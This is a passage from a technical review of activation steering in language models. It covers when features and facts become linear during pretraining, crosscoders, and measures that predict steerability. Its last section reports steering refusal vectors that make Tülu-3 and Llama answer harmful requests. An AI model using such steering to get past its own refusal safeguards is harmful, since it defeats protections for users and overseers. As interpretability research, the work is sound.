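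The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final checkpoints from pretraining and midtraining. Springer and colleagues had also found that pretraining a 1-billion-parameter OLMo for longer could make it worse after fine-tuning. But the new comparison uses two checkpoints chosen for their extreme scores and a few others near them. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing would give 25%, not far below either score. A stronger test would score many checkpoints on the suite first, then check whether the ranking holds after post-training.

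The second proposal is to choose pretraining data that favour inference. The researchers identified which data had pushed OLMo-3 towards copying and which towards inference on the sums during its original training, then continued training an intermediate checkpoint on each group. The first group kept the model copying and the second kept it solving the sums, while randomly chosen data led to more swings. This is the best evidence that the data cause the swings, because changing the data changed the behaviour. However, the researchers used the same test to select the data and measure the result, so the experiment does not show whether the selection would improve prompt control in general.

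The team also used the suite to test claims that simpler internal solutions generalise better. They correlated several measures of complexity, such as how many directions the activations effectively use, with performance across checkpoints. Choosing the best layer for each measure gave average correlations of 0.35 to 0.56, but the same procedure gave 0.4 for a random baseline. None of the measures would be dependable for choosing a checkpoint.

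### Dating the arrival of prompt control

If a model alternates between copying the prompt and inferring the task, a single checkpoint cannot show when prompts began to control it. At 2.19 trillion tokens, OLMo-3 seems unable to infer the task from solved sums, although it did so 20 billion tokens earlier. A success at one checkpoint is just as ambiguous, because the model may fail at the next.

Testing more checkpoints can also make the onset look earlier. Suppose that, over some period, a model has an independent 30% chance of inferring a task at each checkpoint. A team that tests one checkpoint has a 30% chance of seeing a success, while a team that tests ten has a 97% chance of seeing at least one. If both date the onset by the first success, the second team will usually report an earlier date for the same model.

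Averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints would show the long-term trend but hide the alternation. For example, the average of 81%, 0% and 81.7% is 54%, which is not close to any of the three scores. The share of checkpoints that pass a fixed threshold is more informative because it can distinguish a model that is half right at every checkpoint from one that alternates between success and failure.

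Averaging the weights is different because it creates a new model. Wen and colleagues merged groups of five consecutive checkpoints and tested them on the successive-answer tasks. Merging made the swings smaller but did not eliminate them, so they were not just random variation around a stable set of weights.

These problems matter most when a surface pattern in the prompt conflicts with the intended task. A prompt that describes a malicious character and asks for a malicious continuation has no such conflict, so the measurements of prompted traits in OLMo-3 may be more stable. Researchers could check this by testing several prompt formats at groups of neighbouring checkpoints and dating the onset of prompt control to the point after which most checkpoints succeed.

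A transfer test like the one that would help with Crystal could also help explain why a checkpoint fails here. Researchers could take the function vector for subtraction from OLMo-3 at 2.17 trillion tokens and add it to the checkpoint at 2.19 trillion. If the correct answers returned, the later checkpoint probably failed because it didn't form the task representation from the examples or because of competition from copying.

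## When facts and features become linear and start to affect output

A function vector, like any steering vector, is added to a model's activations, so it can control the model only if adding it changes the concept in much the same way in different contexts and the later layers use the changed activations to choose the next word. Studies of facts and grammar in open models have measured separately when each condition is met during pretraining. Their results may help explain why some traits became steerable much earlier than others.

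### What addition can and cannot change

Suppose a model stores the seasons as four points on a circle, with spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). Adding the steering vector (0, 2) pushes any season towards summer. But no single vector moves every season to the next one, because going from spring to summer takes (−1, 1) and going from summer to autumn takes (−1, −1). Moving every season forward requires a rotation, which a steering vector cannot perform, even though an observer could easily read the season from the two coordinates.

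A direction can separate two kinds of text almost perfectly and still have little influence on the output, as the harm directions showed. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) makes a similar distinction for finished models. No method can steer a concept that the residual stream does not yet represent, but a difference of means works when the concept is represented and its direction lines up with the output.

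### A linear map from country to capital

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies when facts take a linear form. An earlier version appeared at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop as *The Mutual Relationship between Corpus Frequency and Linear Representations in Language Models*.

The facts have three parts, such as France (the subject), capital city (the relation) and Paris (the object). When the model reads "France", a middle layer produces an activation s for that word. At the end of the prompt, the last layer produces an activation o, from which the model predicts "Paris". Many nonlinear steps lie between the two, and the researchers asked whether one linear map could replace them for every country:

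o ≈ W · s + b

The matrix W and the vector b stay the same for the whole relation. Following work by Hernandez and colleagues, the team estimated them from eight examples per relation. For each example, they measured how much a slight change in each number in s changes each number in o, and averaged the results.

Suppose, in two dimensions, that W doubles the first number and leaves the second unchanged, and that b is (1, 0). If the activation for France is (1, 2), the map gives (3, 2) for Paris. If the activation for Japan is (2, 1), it gives (5, 1) for Tokyo. The map can also be inverted. To get the answer "Tokyo" to a question about France, the researchers would need to change o by (2, −1), so they would add (1, −1) to the activation for France.

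The team's main score, causality, is the share of such edits that change the model's answer as intended, for example from "trumpet" to "guitar" for Miles Davis. They preferred it to faithfulness, the share of cases in which the map predicts the same object as the model. This is because early checkpoints often predict the same token for everything, and a map that always predicts that token would score high on faithfulness.

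Causality tests a looser kind of linearity than trait steering requires. A trait vector has to work unchanged in every context, whereas each edit in the causality test uses its own vector. For example, changing France to Japan takes a different vector from changing France to Italy.

### How often a fact has to occur

Merullo and colleagues tested 24 relations on eight checkpoints of OLMo 7B and OLMo 1B, taken between 41 billion and about 2 trillion training tokens. They also tested them on the fully trained GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. For the OLMo models, they counted how often a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence before each checkpoint. For GPT-J, they had only document-level counts from its training corpus, the Pile.

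Causality correlated more strongly with these co-occurrence counts (0.82) than with how often the subject (0.66) or object (0.59) appeared. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred an average of about 1,000 times in OLMo 7B, 2,000 in GPT-J, and 4,000 in OLMo 1B. Some relations became linear with fewer occurrences, so these thresholds show when a linear map forms reliably, not the minimum it needs. Smaller models may need more repetition, but the researchers note that three models are too few to establish this.

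The team attributes strong linear maps to repetition rather than length of training, because the same co-occurrence threshold held throughout pretraining. Relations that had passed it by 41 billion tokens already had strong linear maps at that checkpoint, while rare relations still lacked them at the end. Stars and their constellations, for example, co-occurred only about 21 times on average in the whole corpus, and the finished OLMo 7B had a causality of 44% for this relation.

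With a constant threshold, two facts could become linear at opposite ends of training even though the model learned both in the same way. A pair that occurs once every 41 million tokens reaches 1,000 occurrences at the first checkpoint, while a pair 50 times rarer reaches that number only after about 2 trillion tokens, at the end of the run.

Facts did not always become linear at the same time as the model learned to recall them. With a few solved examples in the prompt, OLMo 7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, so it could recall many facts that the linear edits could not change. This resembles the period in which Crystal could write angrily on request but did not respond to an anger vector. By contrast, the relation between foods and their countries at one point had a causality of 65% but an accuracy of only 42%. By the end of training, the two scores were within 11 percentage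 points of each other on average.

### What the correlation leaves open

Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim about frequency, because that would require retraining the same model on text where the facts appear at different frequencies. Common facts may also differ from rare ones in how varied their contexts are. The capital of France appears in many kinds of sentence, while the constellation of a faint star may appear mostly in catalogues. This variety could matter as much as repetition. An experiment could separate the two by adding invented facts to the training text, repeating one sentence a thousand times for some facts and using a thousand different sentences for others.

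The researchers also tried to estimate frequency from linearity. They trained a regression model on OLMo's causality and faithfulness scores and answer probabilities, then applied it to GPT-J. It estimated how often an object appeared in GPT-J's training data to within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 42% for a version based on answer probabilities and accuracy alone. But it did little better than a simple average at estimating how often a subject and object co-occurred, the quantity the thresholds are based on. Individual estimates could be far off. The regression underestimated mentions of Princess Diana by a factor of 4.6 when it used Prince William as the subject, and by a factor of 207 when it used Prince Harry.

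For eight commonsense relations, such as the outside colour of a fruit, the correlation between frequency and causality fell to 0.42. This may be partly because counting exact words misses relevant texts. A text can show what a historian does without containing both "researching history" and "historian". Character traits would be even harder to count.

### One dictionary for many checkpoints

In the frequency study, the researchers chose beforehand which relations to test. A program can instead find the features a model uses, where a feature is a direction in activation space that becomes active on a certain kind of text, such as plural nouns. A sparse autoencoder does this for a single model by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. But if researchers train a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, feature 500 in one dictionary has no particular relation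 to feature 500 in the next.

A crosscoder solves this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints together. It takes the activations of all the checkpoints on the same token and computes one shared list of feature activities, f. It then rebuilds each checkpoint's activation a from that list, using a separate set of directions for each checkpoint c:

rebuilt a(c) = f₁ · d₁(c) + f₂ · d₂(c) + … + a constant vector

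Training minimises this loss, summed over the checkpoints:

loss = Σ ‖a(c) − rebuilt a(c)‖² + λ Σ Σ Ω(fᵢ · ‖dᵢ(c)‖)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises using many features at once, where Ω grows with each feature's contribution, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term includes the length of the direction dᵢ(c) because the crosscoder could otherwise make every fᵢ tiny and every direction very long.

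The length of a feature's direction at each checkpoint shows how strongly that checkpoint represents the feature. For example, a plural-noun feature might have an activity of 2 on the word "teachers". If its direction has length 0 at an early checkpoint and 1.5 at a late one, the feature adds nothing to the early checkpoint's rebuilt activation and adds a vector of length 3 to the late checkpoint's.

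### Two phases of learning in Pythia

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 32 checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000, and dictionaries of up to 98,304 features. As a check, they trained linear probes to detect when each feature was active. The probes made fewer errors at checkpoints where the feature's direction was longer (average correlation between length and error −0.87). A longer direction therefore usually meant better linear separability, which the Crystal study linked to steering.

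Some features existed in the random initial network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens) and then persisted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. A feature's direction before step 1,000 was nearly perpendicular to its direction afterwards, but later changes were gradual. A steering vector taken before step 1,000 would therefore have almost no component along the feature's later direction.

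The researchers describe these changes as two phases. In the statistical learning phase, the model mainly learns how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow it. The model's predictions quickly came close to these frequencies, and its loss approached the lowest value that these statistics allow. In the feature learning phase, the model reduces the loss further by forming many sparse features.

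A measure of how the features share the available dimensions changed at about the same time. Each feature gets the score

D = ‖d‖² / Σ (u · dⱼ)²

where u is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including itself. A feature perpendicular to all others scores 1, while two identical features score ½ each, so the total is roughly the number of dimensions the features fill. In both models this total fell and then rose around the turning point. In the 160-million-parameter model it finally reached about 70% of the dimensions in the layer. Ge and colleagues suggest that the old features first shrink into less space and the new ones then spread out.

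More complex features tended to peak later, but the relationship was weak. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when the features peaked. Features that respond to the previous token arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. Yin and Steinhardt had dated Pythia's induction heads to about step 1,000, so an attention head can form well before the related features in a middle layer.

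The timing of the turn could also be specific to Pythia, the only family the team tested. Pythia's learning rate rises until step 1,430, close to when most features begin to form. OLMo-3 became steerable after about 3,000 steps, which is compatible with an early turn. However, no one has reported a similar crosscoder for its first checkpoints.

### When a feature becomes causally important

A long direction shows that a checkpoint contains a feature, but not that the output depends on it. To measure that dependence, Ge and colleagues used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb must agree with "teachers", not "desk". Removing a few dozen features disrupted the model's performance, and keeping only those features restored it. Features for plural nouns became important first, followed by features that mark the end of the phrase between noun and verb.

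Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, adapted this kind of test to compare checkpoints. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on two or three checkpoints at a time from 1-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM. They chose checkpoints where accuracy or activations changed markedly. In Pythia, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens.

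For each sentence they computed

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

The indirect effect of a feature is the change in m when the researchers set that feature's activity to zero. Suppose the correct verb has a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.3, so m is −0.69. If setting the feature to zero changes both probabilities to 0.45, m rises to 0 and the indirect effect is 0.69. A positive effect means the feature helps the model choose the correct verb.

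The relative indirect effect is each checkpoint's share of the total, ignoring signs:

RelIE(c) = |IE(c)| / Σ |IE|

Effects of 0.14, 0.69 and 0.55 at three checkpoints give shares of the total of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40. The table shows some of the features in Pythia-1B.

| The feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word part "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
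| "man", alone or within a word | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

(Results from Bayazit and colleagues.)

The model first relied largely on particular words and endings, and later on broader grammatical classes. The features it used kept changing between 4 and 286 billion tokens, although its accuracy had already levelled off. A steering vector built from the earlier features might therefore have less effect later in training, even if the model performed just as well.

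In BLOOM, features shared by several languages replaced some that were at first specific to one. The overlap was greatest at the last checkpoint, especially among languages written in the Latin script. Arabic and Hindi shared fewer features with the others.

These shares can exaggerate a change because the team sets average effects below 0.1 to zero. A feature whose effect grows from 0.09 to 0.11 gets shares of 0 and 1, as if it had just become important. The shares also don't show the size or sign of the effect. With so few checkpoints, the method cannot show when between 4 and 286 billion tokens a change happened.

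To save computation, the researchers estimated the indirect effects from gradients, then checked the estimates by removing the ten most important features for each task one at a time. They ranked the features by relative indirect effect, which compares how much each checkpoint depends on a feature. This ranking agreed closely with the results of the removals, with average correlations of 0.945 in Pythia and 0.952 in OLMo. The relative length of the directions agreed less closely, with correlations of 0.787 and 0.843.

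The gap between the two measures was largest in the earliest comparison for Pythia, but in the latest for OLMo, between 33 billion and about 3 trillion tokens. On one agreement task, comparing Pythia at 128 million and 1 billion tokens gave a correlation of 0.934 for relative indirect effect but only 0.316 for relative length. Each figure covers just ten features, but the Pythia results fit the idea that a model early in training can contain a feature that hardly affects its output.

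Removing a feature is also a different intervention from amplifying it. A model may rely on its plural-noun feature to choose the right verb form, yet respond badly when someone doubles the feature's activity. An indirect effect shows that later layers use a feature on ordinary text, which makes steering more plausible but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

### Information that the output does not yet show

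Part of the delay between representation and use can arise in the network's last step, the readout. The readout matrix has one row for each token, and the model scores each token by taking the inner product of its row with the final hidden state. This matrix starts out random and also has to be trained.

For example, plural subjects might differ from singular ones by (0, 1) in the hidden state. If the unembedding row for "are" minus the row for "is" equals (1, 0), adding (0, 1) to the state doesn't affect the choice between the verbs. If training later changes the difference between the rows to (0.6, 0.8), the same addition raises the logit of "are" by 0.8 relative to "is".

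*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found such a gap in Pythia. By step 512 (about 1.1 billion tokens), a probe of the 6.9-billion-parameter model could tell almost perfectly whether a sentence's subject, such as "The keys to the cabinet", was singular or plural, but the model still chose between "is" and "are" at chance. The readouts of other intermediate checkpoints did no better on the same hidden states, so the readout's slow development cannot fully explain the gap. The hidden states probably had to change as well.

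The team also fitted a crosscoder to the readout's rows and found that the rows reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600. They then trained small models of 31 million parameters, varying only the readout's learning rate. Lowering it widened the early gap between what a probe could detect and what the model's output showed. The probe in these runs predicted how common the next word would be. At a quarter of the normal rate, the gap closed by step 2,048 instead of step 1,024, but the final loss hardly changed. The team trained only one model per setting.

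In OLMo-2 7B, the readout changed most between steps 9,000 and 28,000, or roughly 38 to 118 billion tokens, though this period did not stand out clearly from chance. OLMo-3 became steerable towards three traits at 12.6 billion tokens, which would be before this change if its readout developed at a similar pace. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports that OLMo-2 7B's representations of questions became organised by the order in which the prompt mentions people before the model could use that order to find the right fact.

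### From facts and grammar to character traits

Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggested that when a trait emerges in OLMo-3 depends partly on how common it is. Humour took about 236 times as many tokens to become reliably steerable as the first three traits. If every trait needed the same number of examples, humour would have to be about 236 times rarer than those traits in the training text. That seems unlikely for web text, which suggests that frequency alone does not explain the delay.

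Another possible explanation is that the model represents a trait early, but later layers start using that representation only after more training. The grammar results show that such delays occur, but they concern verb endings, where the model chooses between two tokens at a known position. A trait affects many words across a passage, and a judge has to decide whether the passage expresses it.

No published study seems to have tested directly whether frequency or causal use predicts when a trait becomes steerable. The causality scores of Merullo and colleagues come closest, since they measure whether changing an activation changes the answer, but they cover facts rather than traits. Researchers could use a classifier to estimate how often each of 20 or more traits occurs in OLMo-3's training data, and then find when each trait becomes steerable, using the same steering method and relative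 strength for all of them. They could also train a crosscoder on the same checkpoints to see whether a trait's features begin to affect output just before steering starts to work. To establish that frequency is a cause, they would also have to pretrain small models on copies of the data that differ only in how often one trait appears.

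## Predicting which behaviours can be steered

Researchers usually find out whether a behaviour can be steered by trying to steer it at several layers and strengths. Some have looked for a measure, computed beforehand from a finished model's activations, that predicts how well a steering vector will work. A good predictor would save much of this search. If it also worked on a partly trained model, developers would know early which behaviours they could later steer.

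### How unevenly steering works

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured how much the results vary. They made difference-of-means vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most covering one behaviour or opinion each, and tested them on two chat models, Llama-2 7B and Qwen-1.5 14B. They added each vector at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and, for every question, took the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the answer that doesn't. They then fitted a straight line to the average difference at each multiplier and used its slope as their measure of steerability. For example, if the average difference is −1, 0.5 and 2 at multipliers of −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 1.5.

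Some behaviours responded strongly to steering and others hardly at all, and the effect varied even more between individual questions. For several behaviours, the vector moved nearly half of the questions the wrong way. An average doesn't show this, because if half the questions move by +3 and half by −1, the average is still +1.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. One behaviour was easier to steer when the target answer was option B, and another when it was option A, even though the team had balanced the options in the data used to make the vectors. For many behaviours, much of the variation remained unexplained.

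Mostly the same behaviours were easy to steer in both models, so steerability seems to depend more on the behaviour and its dataset than on the model. The vectors also kept much of their effect with new instructions in the prompt. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without those instructions. This is a practical problem, because people mostly want to steer a model towards behaviour it does not already show.

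Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They tried to bring concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge into answers to ordinary requests, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A 0 on any of them makes the final score 0, so a vector that forces the concept in but ruins the text scores 0.

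Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning. Only one steering-vector method came close, a new one that trains a vector to detect a concept and steer towards it at the same time. The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts but steered less well, much like the harm directions, which steered badly despite classifying well. Prompting's advantage might be smaller in base models, which follow instructions less reliably.

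Features from sparse autoencoders did poorly at both detection and steering. However, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found in *Steering LLMs?* that when researchers choose and label the features with a supervised procedure, they can steer almost as well as LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights. The low scores may therefore be due more to how Wu and colleagues selected the features than to the features themselves.

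### Agreement among the individual differences

Subtracting one average from another always gives a vector, even if the examples have little in common. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, therefore measured how well the examples agree. For each question i, he subtracted the activation for the answer without the behaviour from the activation for the answer with it, which gives a difference dᵢ. He then averaged the cosine similarity between these differences and the steering vector v:

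agreement = (1/n) Σ (dᵢ · v) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

We can pair the six activations from the first example of a steering vector as (4, 3) with (1, 5), (5, 1) with (2, 7), and (6, 2) with (3, 6). The differences are (3, −2), (3, −6) and (3, −4), and their average is v = (3, −4). The cosines of the three differences with v are 0.94, 0.98 and 1, so the agreement is 0.98.

The differences (8, 1), (−4, −3) and (5, −10) have the same average as before, so they give the same steering vector. But their cosines with it are 0.50, 0 and 0.98, so the agreement, which is the average cosine, is only 0.49. For the second question, the steering vector is perpendicular to the difference between the two answers.

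Braun tested the chat version of Llama-2 7B on 36 of the datasets that Tan and colleagues had used. He made each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. Steering had larger average effects on behaviours with higher agreement, and it moved fewer questions the wrong way.

He also measured how far apart the two groups of activations lie along the vector:

d′ = |m₁ − m₂| / √(½(s₁² + s₂²))

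Here m₁ and m₂ are the average positions of the two groups along v, and s₁² and s₂² are their variances. In the example, the activations with the behaviour lie at 0, 2.2 and 2.0 along the vector, and those without it at −3.4, −4.4 and −3.0. The averages are 5 apart and the variances average 1, so d′ is 5. The groups hardly overlapped for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, but overlapped considerably for the hardest.

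Changing the extraction prompts did not make the difficult behaviours much easier to steer. Braun tried seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, solved examples and the answer itself. The resulting vectors for a given behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and the same behaviours tended to respond best whichever kind of prompt was used.

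These results come from one model and questions with two fixed answers. The agreement also depends on how the researcher pairs the examples, but the steering vector does not.

### Accessibility through the output vocabulary

Even a consistent direction has no effect if it doesn't change the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* therefore measures how close a concept already is to the model's choice of the next word. The method uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to the hidden state of an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. The linear accessibility A of a concept at that layer is the share of prompts for which the correct token gets the highest score:

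A = prompts with the correct token on top / all prompts

Suppose the six activations come from prompts about places, the first three in Europe and the others in Asia. Suppose also that the readout row is (1, −1) for "Europe" and (−1, 1) for "Asia", with no normalisation before the readout. If these were the only tokens, the correct one would always have the highest score, and A would be 1. If the vocabulary also included "the", with the row (1, 1), "the" would always score highest and A would be 0, even though the activations were the same.

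Adding v = (3, −4) changes a token's score by the inner product of its row with v. The score for "Europe" rises by 7 and the score for "the" falls by 1, so steering could work here even though A is 0. If the row for "Europe" were (4, 3), its score would not change. Accessibility is an indirect measure of whether the vector points towards the right word, and how well it predicts steering has to be tested on real concepts.

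The study used 25 pairs of classes, such as metal and wood, hot and cold, and Europe and Asia. Every answer was a single token, each pair used the same prompt templates, and the two classes had similar numbers of prompts. The researcher compared each concept's highest accessibility at any layer with the largest rise in the target token's probability under steering. The rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 in Pythia 2.8B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. There were results for 24 concepts in Gemma and 23 in each of the other models.

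The matched design was important, because the correlation was only 0.18 across tasks that differed in format and number of possible answers. Character traits also differ from one another in many such ways.

The correlation is also higher because many concepts had almost no accessibility and barely responded to steering. Among concepts with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was 0.50 in Pythia and 0.52 in Gemma, but between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Each of these figures is based on only 9 to 14 concepts. In Pythia and Gemma, accessibility was therefore better for identifying concepts that barely respond to steering than for ranking the rest.

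Accessibility and the effect of steering both rise in later layers, so depth could also produce a correlation between them. After controlling for depth, a correlation of 0.51 remained across Gemma's layers in five tasks. Ordinary probes were much less useful for predicting the effect of steering, because they classified the answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer, even early layers where steering had no effect.

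For four of the five tasks, the layer with the highest accessibility was the best or nearly the best for steering. For geography, the most accessible layer was the last one, where steering barely worked, but excluding the last layer from the choice solved this.

The measure failed for odd and even numbers. Their accessibility in Gemma was 0.27, but steering raised the target's probability by less than 0.01, because the vector pointed more towards thousands of other tokens than towards "odd". The paper also describes gender as a failure, saying that the probability rose by only 0.012 because "she" was already likely. However, its results table gives a rise of 0.151, one of the largest for any concept.

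Accessibility is difficult to apply to character traits because they have no single correct token. For refusal, the paper instead measured how well the activations separate. The factual concepts had no accessibility in the first 70 to 80% of layers, and steering at the middle layer did nothing, but OLMo-3 responded to trait vectors added at a middle layer. The later layers can turn such a vector into many different word choices, so low accessibility at that layer would not rule out steering a trait there.

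### Signal and noise in the activations

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) compared several measures across 38 datasets: 26 on personality and opinions, 5 on truthfulness and 7 on safety. It used six instruction-tuned Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The steering vector and the measures were computed from half of each dataset. Steering was then tested on the other half and measured by the slope that Tan and colleagues introduced.

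The best predictor overall was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (V₁ + V₂)

V₁ and V₂ are the total variances of the two groups, summed over all dimensions. In the two-dimensional example, ‖v‖² is 25 and each group has a variance of 1 in both dimensions, so the ratio is 25/(2 + 2) = 6.25. If every activation were twice as far from its group's average, the variances would be four times as large and the ratio would fall to 1.56, but the steering vector would be the same. Unlike d′, the ratio includes variation perpendicular to the vector.

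Across all datasets and layers, the ratio's rank correlation with steerability was between 0.62 and 0.79, depending on the model. Braun's measure of agreement did about as well, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.81. An estimate of how many dimensions the differences occupy was a poor predictor, and its correlation changed sign between types of dataset.

The researchers then controlled for layers and datasets separately, because a correlation across both could come from either. The ratio's rank correlation over all models was 0.72 when they controlled for layers, which is the relevant comparison for choosing between behaviours. It was 0.56 when they controlled for datasets, which shows how useful the ratio is for choosing a layer.

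To find out why the ratio works, the paper tested it on artificial activations that contained a known direction and many other features. The ratio correlated strongly (0.91) with how closely the estimated vector matched the known direction, but only weakly with the number of other features active at once.

Sampling error partly explains this. With n independent examples in each group, the expected squared error of v is (V₁ + V₂)/n, or ‖v‖²/(n · SNR). If the true SNR is 0.01 and each group has 200 examples, the squared error is half the squared length of v, and the estimated vector has a cosine of about 0.82 with the true one. At an SNR of 0.001, the cosine falls to about 0.41. More examples would solve this. But Braun found that about 150 pairs were enough for a stable vector in most of his datasets, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain most failures. Instead, the vector may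 precisely estimate the wrong direction, such as one that mixes the behaviour with something that accompanies it.

Some of the correlation comes from how the slope is measured. The test adds multiples of v at its original length, so a longer vector gives a stronger push at the same multiplier. A longer vector also has a higher signal-to-noise ratio. Bhattarai and Alhanai checked this on the personality datasets and found that the ratio predicted steerability better than the squared length of v alone in five of the six models. Giving every vector the same length relative to the activations, as in the OLMo-3 experiments, would be a stronger control.

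| Measure | Source | Models | Concepts | Rank correlation with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement and d′ | Braun | one, 7 billion parameters | 36 datasets | statistically significant |
| Linear accessibility | *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* | five, 1.5 to 8 billion | 23 or 24 pairs of classes | 0.86 to 0.91 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Bhattarai and Alhanai | six, 3 to 14 billion | 38 datasets | 0.62 to 0.79 |

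The correlations do not show which measure is best, because the studies used different concepts and measured steering differently. All three studies measured changes in the logits or probabilities of fixed answers. Bhattarai and Alhanai point out that steering might strongly change a behaviour with good separation but also make the model's writing worse.

### Writing styles, new tasks and combined vectors

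In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested steering on longer texts. They used the persona-vector method to make vectors for 36 writing styles and added them to the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B. For each vector, they searched for the layer and strength that expressed the style most strongly while keeping coherence at or above 75 out of 100.

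In both models, the ten most effective styles included bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. The ten least effective in both included tweets, third-person perspective, question-and-answer form, rhyme, conditional expressions and screenplays. Some styles worked well in only one model, such as emojis in Qwen and onomatopoeia in Llama.

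Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for styles that the models often use anyway and that affect the whole text. The method adds the same vector at every token, whereas rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines. Rhetorical questions fit this explanation less well, since they affect only some sentences.

The team then used the vectors to steer the models as they summarised documents and wrote emails. Many styles became weaker, especially in summaries. Second-person narrative and headers transferred badly in both models, while the tweet style became much stronger. Part of the change could come from the scoring, because the team used a different judge and scale for the new tasks. Even so, a style can rank near the bottom in one test and improve sharply in another, so a forecast of its steerability has to specify the task.

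Combining vectors weakened their effects. The table shows the results of steering towards two styles at once. The first number is the change in the average style score compared with steering towards each style alone, and the second is coherence. Style and coherence are both scored from 0 to 100.

| How the team combined two vectors | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Remove their overlap, then add both | −28.5; 36.8 | −15.7; 56.0 |
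| Add each at a different layer | −26.6; 40.5 | −18.9; 47.7 |
| Average them at their tuned strengths | −29.9; 47.9 | −19.9; 65.0 |
| Average them at equal length, layer 16 | −40.1; 97.0 | −25.7; 94.5 |
| Average them at equal length, layer 20 | −20.1; 75.9 | −22.7; 87.6 |

(Results from Subbiah and colleagues.)

Only averaging the vectors at equal length kept the text coherent in both models, though one style often dominated the other. Coherence rose with the number of vectors averaged this way. With four vectors, most methods no longer expressed the styles at all, or scored below zero on a scale from −2 to 2.

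Geometry can explain much of this. Averaging n perpendicular vectors of length 1 and multiplying the result by a strength α gives each style a push of α/n and a total push of length α/√n. With four styles, each gets a quarter of the push it would get alone, and the total push is half as long as for one style, so the text becomes more coherent as the styles fade. Raising α, as the team suggests, would strengthen each style. But giving all four their full push would require a total push twice as long as for one style, which could make the text incoherent again.

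### Choosing examples from the model's own training data

If the quality of the vector limits steering, building it from better examples might help. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais et al., 2026) proposed taking these examples from the model's own fine-tuning data. It tested this on refusal in Tülu-3 8B, whose fine-tuning data are public. The control was Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model but no known training on these datasets.

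They made a vector from each of seven sources, using 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers. They then counted how many harmful requests steering could make the model answer and how many harmless ones it could make the model refuse. A request counted as a success if steering changed the outcome at any tested strength without making the answer degenerate. The score is the average of the two success rates.

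| Source of examples | Part of Tülu's training data | Tülu | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| WildJailbreak | yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| CoCoNot | yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| CoCoNot, examples left out of training | no | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| HH-RLHF | no | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | no | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| Do-Not-Answer | no | 0.730 | 0.667 |

(Results from Bodin and colleagues.)

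On average, the sources from Tülu's training data scored 0.066 higher than the others in Tülu. But they scored 0.090 higher in Llama, which had probably not been trained on them, so these datasets may simply provide better examples for any similar model. Much of the difference in Tülu also comes from one weak source, Do-Not-Answer, and without it the difference shrinks to 0.012. In the closest comparison, between the two sets of CoCoNot examples, the set used in training had no advantage.

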